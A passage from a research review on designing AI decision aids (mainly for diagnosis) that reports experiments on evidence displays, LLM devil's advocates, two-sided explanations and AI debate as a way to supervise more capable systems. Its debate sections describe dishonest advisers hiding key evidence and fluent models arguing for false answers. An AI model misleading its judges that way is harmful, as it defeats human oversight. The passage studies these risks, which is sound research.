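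When the evidence strongly favours one diagnosis, the doctor has in effect received a recommendation, and if it is wrong she may anchor on it as she would on a single answer. She can also see when the evidence is nearly balanced, but a ranked list with percentages would show that too, and she could read it faster.

Showing the evidence gives users a chance to correct the system. Suppose it lists the absence of fever as evidence against pneumonia, but the doctor knows that the patient took paracetamol an hour ago, which could have lowered the patient's temperature. She can discount that finding and reconsider the rest. She couldn't do this if the system showed only a percentage, because she wouldn't know how much of it depended on the absence of fever.

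Le and colleagues allow for such corrections in a second formula, which multiplies each weight by the importance the user gives it:

total for h = γ₁ × weight₁ + γ₂ × weight₂ + … + γₙ × weightₙ

Setting γ to 0 removes a finding. In the researchers' example, dense hair in an image of a skin lesion has a large weight, although a dermatologist knows it is irrelevant. Careless use of this adjustment can also discard good evidence. In the experiment, the researchers told people that fireplaces, kitchens and air conditioning were less important because owners can change them easily. But a fireplace may help predict a house's price even if it is easy to add.

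### Evidence that people can edit

Several newer designs let the user change the evidence. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that extends the weight of evidence to images. It finds visual features that a person could recognize, rather than individual pixels, and calculates how strongly each feature supports or counts against a diagnosis. In the demonstration, the user picks a type of skin cancer and sees the evidence for and against it.

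*Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) goes further with a prototype for the same kind of diagnosis. The program lists features it has found in the image, and the doctor can confirm them, correct them or add her own. The display distinguishes evidence she has confirmed (blue dots) from evidence only the AI has reported (grey dots). She drags the diagnoses she wants to consider into her own list and can move evidence from the supporting side to the opposing side. The designers expect doctors may anchor on one striking feature before checking the rest. Withholding the recommendation does not prevent this form of anchoring.

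Marking unconfirmed evidence might help when the program has misread a feature. It wouldn't have helped with the misleading house, where the six facts were presumably true but suggested a false conclusion.

Other researchers organize the evidence as an argument. Marginean and Groza (2026), in *From ML Predictions to Informed Diagnostic Assistance Using the Toulmin Model*, divide a diagnosis from an image into parts identified by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. For the woman with chest pain, these might be:

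- **Claim:** she has a pulmonary embolism.
- **Grounds:** she is breathless and her pulse is 110.
- **Warrant:** a clot that blocks blood flow through the lung can cause both.
- **Qualifier:** probably.
- **Rebuttal:** unless she has pneumonia, which would also explain the cough.

This format makes the weak points of a diagnosis easier to find, but it still starts by showing the doctor one favoured answer. It is therefore closer to a recommendation with an objection attached than to Miller's proposal.

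Computational argumentation treats a decision as a network of arguments. Some support a claim, while others attack it or one another, and fixed rules determine the claim's strength from all of them. A language model can write the arguments, while the rules produce the conclusion. Because the conclusion follows from the arguments on the screen, a doctor can reject one and see whether the conclusion changes. By contrast, the bars in a SHAP chart describe a prediction the model has already made, and deleting one doesn't change how the model works.

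Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, point out that earlier systems of this type could only handle choices between two options fixed in advance. This is a serious limitation in diagnosis, where a doctor may be considering three diseases or twenty. Users could also contest only individual decisions. If a patient had taken paracetamol, which can hide a fever, a doctor could tell the system to ignore the missing fever, but she would have to repeat the correction for the next such patient. Dejl and colleagues propose a system in which people can make corrections that apply beyond a single case.

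A general correction would save doctors work, but a mistaken one would affect every later patient it applied to. It is also unclear how often people would notice evidence that needs correcting. In the house-price and income experiments, they could read the system's evidence but not change it.

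## Do machine-written objections and two-sided arguments help people judge advice?

A language model can write the case for or against a diagnosis, so a doctor doesn't have to assemble it from separate pieces of evidence. It can write objections to a recommendation, or arguments for two rival answers for the doctor to choose between. In one experiment, groups made slightly better decisions when a program kept questioning an AI's advice. In another, arguments for both answers made people less likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Debates between two advisers have helped most when the judges couldn't read the source material.

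### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Management researchers have long compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which someone argues for a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, as ways of creating disagreement in a group. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that both techniques had improved group performance. A single AI recommendation is much like unchallenged expert advice, so an objection might help there too.

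The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic could replace someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people discussed a compensation case and read arguments that the researchers had written in advance. In some groups, one member argued for high compensation out of apparent conviction. In others, that member made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

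*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an earlier comparison in which people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view. A new experiment in the paper measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. Sincere dissent worked better than a devil's advocate, whether the advocate's real opinion matched the assigned argument, contradicted it or was unknown. So even an advocate who believed the argument was less useful than a sincere dissenter when people knew that somebody had assigned it.

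In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A doctor might treat a program's objection as a formality, especially if every recommendation comes with one. But Nemeth and colleagues measured how much thinking the dissent stimulated, and a routine objection could still prevent mistakes if it points out a fact the doctor has missed.

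### A program that objects to the AI or to the group

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, as the devil's advocate. They hoped a program would avoid the weaknesses of human advocates, who may argue half-heartedly and worry about annoying the group.

The experiment had 350 online participants in 120 groups that each started with three members. Each group predicted whether each of eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw an AI's prediction and discussed the case by text. The majority's final view became the group's decision. In four of the five conditions, a program with a red skull as its picture joined the discussion.

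| Target of the objections | When the program objected | Groups | Clearest difference from groups with no program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | – | 24 | – |
| The AI's prediction | Only at the start | 28 | Followed correct advice more often (p = 0.062) |
| The AI's prediction | Throughout | 28 | More accurate decisions (p = 0.047) |
| The group's majority | Only at the start | 23 | None |
| The group's majority | Throughout | 17 | None |

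The programs that objected only at the start wrote three criticisms of fewer than 20 words each. The others responded to the discussion in three steps:

1. Decide whether a member's message analyses the case, asks a question or does neither.
2. If it analyses the case, decide whether the member agrees with the target.
3. If so, write one or two sentences that challenge the member's reasoning.

Groups whose program challenged the AI throughout were 0.135 standard deviations more accurate than groups without a program. On a yes-or-no decision, that is at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly one extra correct decision for every 16 defendants. The difference had a p-value of 0.047, which would not be significant after correcting for the four comparisons with the control group.

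None of the programs reliably reduced overreliance. The researchers had trained the AI on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier offences, and it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment, compared with 62.5% of the others. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the others, although people needed more protection from the AI's errors in the first group. The program had the AI's prediction but no information about how the researchers had trained it, so it had little basis for a more specific warning.

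Oddly, objecting to the AI at the start seemed to make groups follow its correct advice more often. This may be chance, but a weak objection can also reassure people, as implausible alternatives did in Hirt and Markman's study. Similarly, Nemeth's participants responded to an assigned critic by defending their original view.

Chiang and colleagues suggest that challenging the majority failed because the model's arguments weren't persuasive enough, or because the criticism hurt the group's confidence. Another weakness of the design is that there were only two possible answers, so a program that always opposed the majority argued for the AI's answer whenever the group disagreed with the AI. If a group had correctly rejected a wrong prediction, the program would have argued for accepting it.

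We can't learn much from the experiment about objections to an accurate aid. The AI was right about roughly 56% of the defendants, so a program that always objects to it is justified almost half the time. If an aid is right for 90% of patients, the same program would argue against nine correct diagnoses for every wrong one.

### More discussion and less satisfaction

Groups talked more when their program objected to the AI throughout, writing about 198 more words than groups with no program. They didn't rate the work as more mentally demanding, rushed or frustrating, but they rated their own performance lower than groups whose program objected only at the start did. They also rated their teammates' information less useful, at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups with no program.

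So the most accurate groups were the least pleased with how they had done. Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad here, since an AI that is right 56% of the time should leave people unsure. But people who feel they are doing badly may switch the program off. Participants also complained that the program repeated itself and asked about facts that weren't in the defendant's profile, and some groups ignored it.

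*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested a similar devil's advocate program in groups whose members had unequal power. One junior member said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing, but others doubted that it changed the outcome enough to justify the effort. Based on the interviews, the paper proposes the untested hypothesis that moderate criticism improves decisions and satisfaction while too much overloads people.

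*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares machine-written counterarguments with minority members' own opinions, which a program rewords and passes on anonymously. The counterarguments improved the group's atmosphere, but people often felt less safe and less satisfied when the program relayed their opinions. Under Nemeth's theory, the reworded opinions should have an advantage because they are sincere dissent, but only if people are willing to have a program deliver them.

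A program can also argue for a rival option instead of only against the favourite. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to identify the job applicant a group prefers, pick a plausible rival and present the facts in the rival's favour in no more than 75 words. In the earlier example of the woman with chest pain, the program would make a short case for pneumonia. This would give the doctor a specific alternative to consider, which an objection that embolism is uncertain would not.

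### Who should write the objection?

In the earlier experiments without AI, people had to come up with their own reasons against an anchor, while Chiang's participants only had to read the criticisms and could ignore them.

An aid could instead ask the doctor to type one reason why embolism might be wrong before she accepts the recommendation. Chiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and two co-authors in which designs that forced people to think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance. Those designs didn't ask people to argue against the advice, so they are only indirect evidence for this kind of prompt.

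A doctor who writes her own objection has to think about the case, and she has information the program doesn't. But she can't list a disease that doesn't occur to her. Kämmer's medical students gained little from being told to think of alternatives and much more from a list that included the right one. A machine-written objection could suggest a disease the doctor missed, and she could then explain why it does or doesn't fit. She also shouldn't have to find many reasons, because Sanna's participants did badly when asked for ten.

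### An explanation for each verdict

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, went further and removed the recommendation. They asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims such as "Neptune has more than 13 moons" were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, which other people had written to be difficult. There were 16 people in each of five groups:

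- one saw only the claims;
- one saw ten passages that a search program had found on Wikipedia;
- one saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation;
- one saw two explanations from ChatGPT, for why the claim was true and why it was false;
- one saw the passages together with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation.

ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people were right, depending on whether ChatGPT's verdict was.

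| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One verdict with an explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one verdict | 87% | 43% |

Each claim had only two possible answers, so everyone who was wrong when ChatGPT was wrong had given the same answer as ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was wrong, people therefore overrelied on it 65% of the time with one explanation and 44% of the time with explanations for both verdicts. People who saw no help gave the same wrong answers 51% of the time, so a single explanation misled people about some claims they would otherwise have judged correctly, and explaining both verdicts removed this harm.

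But under-reliance rose from 13% to 27%. Weighted by how often ChatGPT was right, people's overall accuracy was about 69% with both explanations and 76% with one. Showing both raised accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 when ChatGPT was right, so it would improve overall accuracy only if ChatGPT was wrong about more than 40% of the claims (14 / 35).

The Wikipedia passages did at least as well as the two explanations, although the small differences could be due to chance. People spent 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages, compared with 1.0 with a single explanation. Showing the passages with the verdict didn't clearly reduce overreliance, even though people spent 2.7 minutes per claim and could have checked the explanation against the passages.

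Si and colleagues also asked people how they had decided. Those who saw both explanations most often said they compared how convincing the two were (42% of the reasons). Another 27% of the reasons were that both explanations came to the same conclusion. ChatGPT sometimes couldn't make a case for the false verdict and argued for the true one instead, even under the heading for the opposite side.

This accidentally gave people a strong clue. A newer model that can argue competently for either verdict would remove that clue, so two-sided explanations might work less well now than they did in 2023.

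### Two advisers or one

Letting two advisers answer each other might make it easier to see which is wrong. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this kind of debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. This works if defending a lie is harder than exposing one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

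The first tests with human judges were disappointing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argued for either the right answer or a wrong answer to a question. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 online judges had 90 seconds to look at the story. Some also saw quotations the writers had picked, and some saw both the quotations and the arguments.

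Quotations helped judges, who were most accurate when they saw them without arguments. A quarter of those who answered a later survey said they had mistrusted the arguments. Their mistrust was sensible because one argument in each pair supported a wrong answer.

The writers had worked independently, so neither had to address the other's points. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), other writers added a reply to each argument. A selected group of judges had up to five minutes for each decision and could decline to answer. With the arguments and replies, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Without them, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Chance could explain these differences.

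Later experiments had better results. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, most of the people arguing were members of a university debating team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultations with a single adviser. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the advisers were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after talking to one adviser and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

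| | One round | Round with replies | University debaters | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the judge read the story? | For 90 seconds | For up to 5 minutes | No | No |
| Length of the debate | One argument per side | An argument and a reply per side | 2.7 rounds on average; the judge chose when to stop | Three rounds |
| What debate had to beat | The same quotations without arguments | The same quotations without arguments | One adviser | One adviser |
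| Did debate help? | No | No | Yes, by 10 points | Yes, by 10 points |

All four experiments used questions from the same collection, but only some judges could read the story. In the early experiments, judges could look for the answer in the story, and the comparison group saw the same quotations, so only the arguments could make a difference. In the later ones, judges hadn't seen the story and knew only what the advisers told them about it. Much of the rise from 60% to 88% in Khan's experiment must therefore come from information that the unaided judges didn't have.

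The comparison with one adviser is fairer because Khan and colleagues gave both formats the same total number of words. Two opposed advisers helped the judge more than a single adviser did. But the single adviser, unlike an aid a doctor would use, argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the judge learned nothing from which answer it supported.

A rough calculation from Michael's results shows how much judges' accuracy depends on how often a single adviser is right. When a single human adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges were still right 60% of the time. For their overall accuracy to be 74%, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer. If the adviser argued for the right answer 90% of the time, judges would therefore be right about 85% of the time (0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 60), the same as with debate within the margin of error. Judges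 who knew that the adviser was usually right would probably trust it more, so they would accept more of its correct answers but also more of its mistakes.

The doctor with chest-pain patients is more like the judges in the early experiments than the judges in the later ones. She can examine the patient and read the record, so an argument helps her only if it contains something she wouldn't learn from that evidence.

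### Judges who already have an opinion

Before 91% of the debates, Michael's judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so they had no strong first judgment for the arguments to correct. Two newer studies asked people for an answer beforehand.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after reading a debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consulting one adviser. Accuracy with the single adviser dropped most among people with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 55.9%, while people in the same group who read a debate improved from 64.2% to 71.1%.

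In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. They collected 507 human judgments on scientific topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, and had about half the judges start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultation.

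The result is weaker than it sounds. The debate group started well below 50%, so people who changed their answers at random would also have improved. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, chance could easily explain the gap between 57.6% and 48.8%, and it could also explain why the debate group did better than a coin toss. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that test gave a p-value of 1.0, which is no evidence of a benefit.

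These two studies measure whether arguments can move people away from their own beliefs, so they are about confirmation bias. None of the debate experiments measured anchoring on an AI's recommendation, because the debates didn't include one. The order of the arguments could still create an anchor. In Lee's experiment, people seemed to give too much weight to the first passage they read, while Carro and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour whoever speaks second. Carro's debaters therefore wrote their arguments at the same time, and the researchers swapped the order in half of the debates.

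### Can a fluent argument for a false answer win?

All these formats can require a program to write arguments for something false. If those arguments are persuasive, people who would have been right may change their minds.

Seeing an argument for the wrong verdict can mislead people. Si and colleagues cite a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins. ChatGPT's explanation for "false" correctly gave his rank as fifth, but its explanation for "true" gave it as third just as confidently, and some people believed it. On the claims that ChatGPT got right, people's accuracy was 14 points lower when they also saw an argument for the wrong verdict.

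However, even these people did better than with no help, getting 73% right instead of 61%. In the COVID-19 study, a single adviser talked people with mainstream views out of correct answers. A rival adviser gave them a reason to doubt a false argument, and their accuracy rose. Michael's error analysis explains why a rival can help. In 52% of the mistakes after consultations, a dishonest adviser had kept the key evidence from the judge, and an opponent in a debate could have quoted it.

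Khan and colleagues tested how more persuasive advisers affect accuracy, using language models as judges. Judges got more answers right when both debaters became more persuasive, because the improvement helped the debater defending the correct answer more, but they got more wrong when a single adviser became more persuasive. If people respond the same way, one-sided advice from better models will be more likely to mislead them, and debate will be more useful.

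That advantage for the truth probably depends on evidence that the judge can trust. Khan's advisers could mark quotations that a program had checked against the story, and the judges were told to trust only those. Torre's invented ranking had no such check. Carro's debaters had no checked quotations either, and despite a far more capable model the judges ended up right only 57.6% of the time. Carro's judges also started with more false beliefs, so the missing checks may not be the main reason. An aid could give a doctor a similar check by linking "no leg swelling" to the entry in the patient's record. A general statement such as "pneumonia often causes this kind of pain" would be harder to check.

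The honest side also has to argue well. In 46% of the mistakes in Michael's human debates, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from that debater. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 made little use of the story and often repeated the same quotations. When it was the only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one, perhaps because it lied badly. Designers can't count on AI staying bad at defending wrong answers, a weakness ChatGPT also showed with false verdicts.

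People can also protect themselves by not deciding. In Parrish's experiment with replies, the researchers later changed the scoring so that judges did best by answering only when they were at least 75% sure. Judges then gave wrong answers about 13% of the time, with or without arguments, and declined to answer about a fifth of the questions. A doctor has a similar option when there is time to order another test before treating the patient.

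### When balance misleads

Two arguments of equal length suggest that the two answers are about equally likely. For the woman with chest pain, the system gives pulmonary embolism a 60% probability and muscular pain 10%. A language model could write a good paragraph for each, citing her fast pulse in one and her pain when inhaling in the other, and the doctor couldn't tell from them that the first diagnosis is six times as probable. Adding the percentages would make the difference clear, but it would also show the doctor which diagnosis the system favors, as a single recommendation does.

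The distortion is greatest when the system has good reason to be sure. If the program gave embolism a 95% probability, it would still have to argue for the rival diagnosis, and a program that writes well would find something to say. If an objection appears with every recommendation, she also can't use it to tell which diagnoses are doubtful. Objections would be more informative if the program raised them only when a rival diagnosis was reasonably likely, because they would then indicate real doubt. This still wouldn't protect her when the system is confidently wrong.

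A debate can also leave out the right answer. In every debate experiment here, the judges knew that one of the two answers was correct, so they could choose one just by finding flaws in the other. A doctor who hears one adviser argue for embolism and another for pneumonia might do the same, and conclude from a weak case for pneumonia that the patient has an embolism. If the patient actually has an inflamed heart lining, both advisers are wrong, and neither has any reason to mention that diagnosis.

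## How much accuracy is lost when the single answer is withheld?

Withholding an AI's answer helps people when the answer is wrong and hurts them when it is right, so the net effect depends on how often the AI is right. In the house-price experiment, people judged better with evidence on every option than with a recommendation, but the system was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, they would judge better with the recommendation once the system was right more than about 76% of the time, or perhaps only 61%. The main alternative, asking people for their own judgment before showing them the answer, has a similar tradeoff.

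### The break-even point

If p is the share of cases the AI gets right, hiding its answer changes people's accuracy as follows:

change = (1 − p) × gain when the AI is wrong − p × loss when the AI is right

The two formats are equally accurate when the change is zero:

break-even p = gain / (gain + loss)

In the experiment by Le and colleagues, overreliance was 20.6 points lower with evidence on every option than with a recommendation, and under-reliance was 6.6 points higher. If everyone who stopped following a wrong prediction chose the right price range instead, the break-even point is 20.6 / (20.6 + 6.6), or about 76%. (Le and colleagues did not make this calculation, which applies their averages to systems they didn't test.)

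That assumption is generous because there were three price ranges, so someone who rejected a wrong prediction could still pick the other wrong one. If only half of these people found the right answer, as they would by guessing between the two remaining ranges, the gain shrinks to 10.3 points and the break-even point falls to about 61%. With seven possible diagnoses, the break-even point could fall further.

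The table shows how people's accuracy would change, in percentage points, if evidence on every option replaced the recommendation.

| How often the AI is right | If everyone who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one | If half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | +7.0 | +1.8 |
| 60% | +4.3 | +0.1 |
| 80% | −1.2 | −3.2 |
| 90% | −3.9 | −4.9 |

If an aid is right 90% of the time, the 6.6-point rise in under-reliance applies to nine times as many cases as the 20.6-point fall in overreliance, so comparing the two figures directly understates the effect of the rise.

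Even on the generous assumption, the break-even point is only 46% for people who saw unlabelled evidence, because they rejected many more correct predictions. Hiding the answer therefore loses a lot of accuracy unless the screen shows something useful instead.

The 76% break-even point is also imprecise. Given the spread of scores among the roughly 100 people in each group, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to over 90%, even assuming that everyone who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one.

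People might also behave differently with a more accurate aid. The participants didn't know how often the system was right. People who knew that an aid was very accurate would probably accept more of its recommendations, both right and wrong. A better system might also produce clearer evidence for the right option, so that fewer people would reject it. But its remaining mistakes might be mostly like the misleading house, where everyone who saw the evidence chose the wrong price. These changes would move the break-even point in different directions, and nobody has measured by how much.

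### Asking for the person's own judgment first

A designer who doesn't want to lose the AI's good answers can show its recommendation only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis, so it can't anchor her first answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two others meant to make people think. One made people wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, and the other showed it only if they pressed a button. The researchers analysed the answers of 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how often participants identified it.

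| | No AI | Recommendation shown at once | Designs that make people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Overreliance fell from 64% to 48%, but overall accuracy hardly changed. These averages imply that the designs made people about 5 points less accurate on meals the AI got right, which cancelled most of the gain on meals it got wrong. By the same formula as before, the designs would reduce accuracy if the AI were right more than roughly 80% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people using the designs still did much worse than people with no AI.

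Buçinca and colleagues report the three designs together because they found no significant differences between them, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit, if any, came from asking people for their own judgment first.

The re-arrest study from the opening section tested that design alone. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, had 531 online workers judge whether offenders would be arrested again. Final predictions were right 57.6% of the time when people answered before seeing the AI's risk estimate and 57.4% when they saw it from the start.

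People who saw the AI's estimate at once gave final estimates an average of 16.1 percentage points away from it, compared with 13.3 for those who answered first. Anchoring on the AI's estimate should have produced the opposite result. One possible reason is that a chance to answer again right after seeing the AI's number encourages people to change their answer. People who answered first also reported revising their risk estimates in 59% of cases, compared with 36% in the other group.

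Guo and colleagues reanalysed these data and judged answering first slightly more favourably. People who answered first were closer to the right overall level of reliance on the AI, but slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Poor choices about when to follow the AI caused most of the loss in the law-school questions that the same team reanalysed, so answering first may not fix the larger problem.

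### When radiologists answer first

A specialist may hold on to her first diagnosis more firmly than online workers, who have little reason to defend a first guess about a stranger. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists X-rays of 40 dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could then revise them.

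When the AI reported a finding, radiologists who saw its answer immediately agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. The difference was larger for non-urgent findings (76% vs. 65%) than for urgent ones (67% vs. 65%). The researchers suggest that radiologists took more care over urgent findings, but they divided the findings by urgency only after seeing the main results, so another study would need to test this pattern.

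On the findings that radiologists are least likely to dispute, those who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. Based on these rounded figures, answering first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 67% of the time. The groups were too small to estimate that threshold precisely, but the AI was right on about 94% of all the findings, far above it.

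Radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with it. The doctors who kept to their own lists after consulting AMIE behaved similarly. Answering first may keep doctors from anchoring on the AI's answer because they anchor on their own instead.

### Would the AI do better alone?

The radiologists in both groups were less accurate (91% and 90%) than the AI alone (94%). Accuracy is a poor measure here because only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so someone who reported nothing would have been right about 93% of the time. But the AI also raised fewer false alarms than the radiologists and missed about as many findings.

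Doctors using AMIE also did worse than AMIE alone, and the same pattern appears outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
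| Person with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same comparison, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same comparison, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |

People usually did better with an AI's help, but when the AI was more accurate than they were, they usually did worse with it than it did alone. In one experiment, the AI alone was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. When classifying photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at recognizing when to trust it.

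The meta-analysis didn't compare recommendations with formats that hide the answer, but it helps put the accuracy lost by hiding it in proportion. Suppose a system was right 90% of the time and people used it the way Le and colleagues' participants used theirs. They would be right at most 77% of the time with a recommendation, and at most 73% with evidence on every option. Letting people overrule the system would lower accuracy by 13 points compared with accepting every prediction, and hiding the answer would lower it by about 4 more.

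The results behind this average varied greatly between experiments, and most of the variation is unexplained. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of answers. Combining people and AI did better on tasks such as writing and making images, although the average gain of 0.19 over the better of the two could be due to chance. Comparing a pair with the better of two measured scores is also slightly biased against the pair, because the better score is sometimes higher by luck.

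The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they are limited evidence about people working with the language models of 2026. If newer models beat people at more tasks, more decisions will resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task. A person's contribution will then depend more on spotting the model's mistakes. Displays may not help much with that, since on average neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together.

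Dividing the work in advance, so that the AI does only the parts it is clearly better at, might help more. Only three of the experiments tried this, and their positive average of 0.22 is far too uncertain to rely on.

### Hiding the answer only when the AI is unsure

An aid can use different formats for different patients. Buçinca and colleagues propose that designs that make people think be used only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The break-even formula may offer a way to choose those cases, if the system's percentages are sound.

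Suppose an aid is right for 85 of 100 patients. Its confidence is high for 60 of them, and it is right for 57 of those. Its confidence is lower for the other 40, and it is right for 28 (70%). If doctors who reject a wrong answer always find the right one, hiding the aid's answer for all 100 patients would lose about 2.5 correct decisions, while hiding it only for the 40 lower-confidence patients would gain about 0.6. If those doctors find the right answer only half the time, hiding the aid's answer for just those 40 patients would lose about 0.6.

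The system gives its leading diagnosis for the woman with chest pain a probability of 60%, which is below both break-even points. Her doctor should therefore do at least as well with the evidence as with the recommendation. The expected gain is between almost nothing and 4 points. These numbers come from online workers judging house prices, so a hospital would need to measure its own doctors before choosing a threshold.

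### Time, effort and dislike

The extra thinking may take more time. When judging houses, people took no longer with evidence than with a recommendation, but they took about 10 to 20 seconds longer per decision in the experiments with incomes and word puzzles. In the re-arrest study, people who answered first spent 14.9 minutes on the survey instead of 11.4, since they had to answer many of the questions twice. However, the veterinary radiologists in both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Those who saw the AI's answers at once may have spent time considering them, while the others spent that time on their own diagnosis.

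People may also object to being slowed down. In the meal experiment, participants rated the designs that made them think as more complex than an immediate recommendation (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but didn't clearly trust or like them less. Higher ratings for trust and liking went with worse performance when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that chooses an aid based on doctors' preferences could end up with one that misleads them more. The radiologists who answered first seldom used the AI's advice, which may explain why they also rated it as less useful.

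Buçinca and colleagues warn that designs like these may mainly benefit people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11% of the time with these designs, compared with 2% when they saw the recommendation immediately. Among people low in the trait, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

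However, the two groups gained about equally at the simpler task of finding the right ingredient. High scorers went from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%. The warning therefore depends on the measure used. High scorers also trusted and liked the designs less, so the people who benefit most may be the first to ask to return to the old screen.

### Learning from the aid

Some loss of accuracy might be worthwhile if people learn enough to make better decisions later. A doctor who has to work out a diagnosis from the evidence may learn more than she would by copying it, and may recognize the next case herself.

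Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina studied this idea in 2022 by showing people an explanation without the AI's answer. They reasoned that people who had to reach the answer themselves would process the explanation more carefully and learn from it. Le and colleagues cite this study as a sign that withholding the answer can help, but participants in their own study often ignored unlabelled evidence about house prices. Le and colleagues think the explanations in the earlier study led more directly to the answer. If so, people can learn from an explanation only if they can use it without already knowing the AI's answer.

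Designers may be able to show the answer and still help people learn. In the experiment with exercise choices, people learned more when the explanation compared the AI's choice with a likely human one, even though they saw the recommendation throughout. Having people answer before seeing the recommendation was not clearly better for learning.

The meta-analysis gives another reason to value learning, since people improved on the AI's results mainly on tasks where they outperformed it. A doctor whose own skill declines may become less able to catch the AI's mistakes, and that loss wouldn't appear in a half-hour experiment.

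### When errors are rare but grave

The break-even formula counts every wrong decision equally. In medicine, some wrong decisions do far more harm than others, so the balance between showing and withholding the answer can change even when the aid is very accurate.

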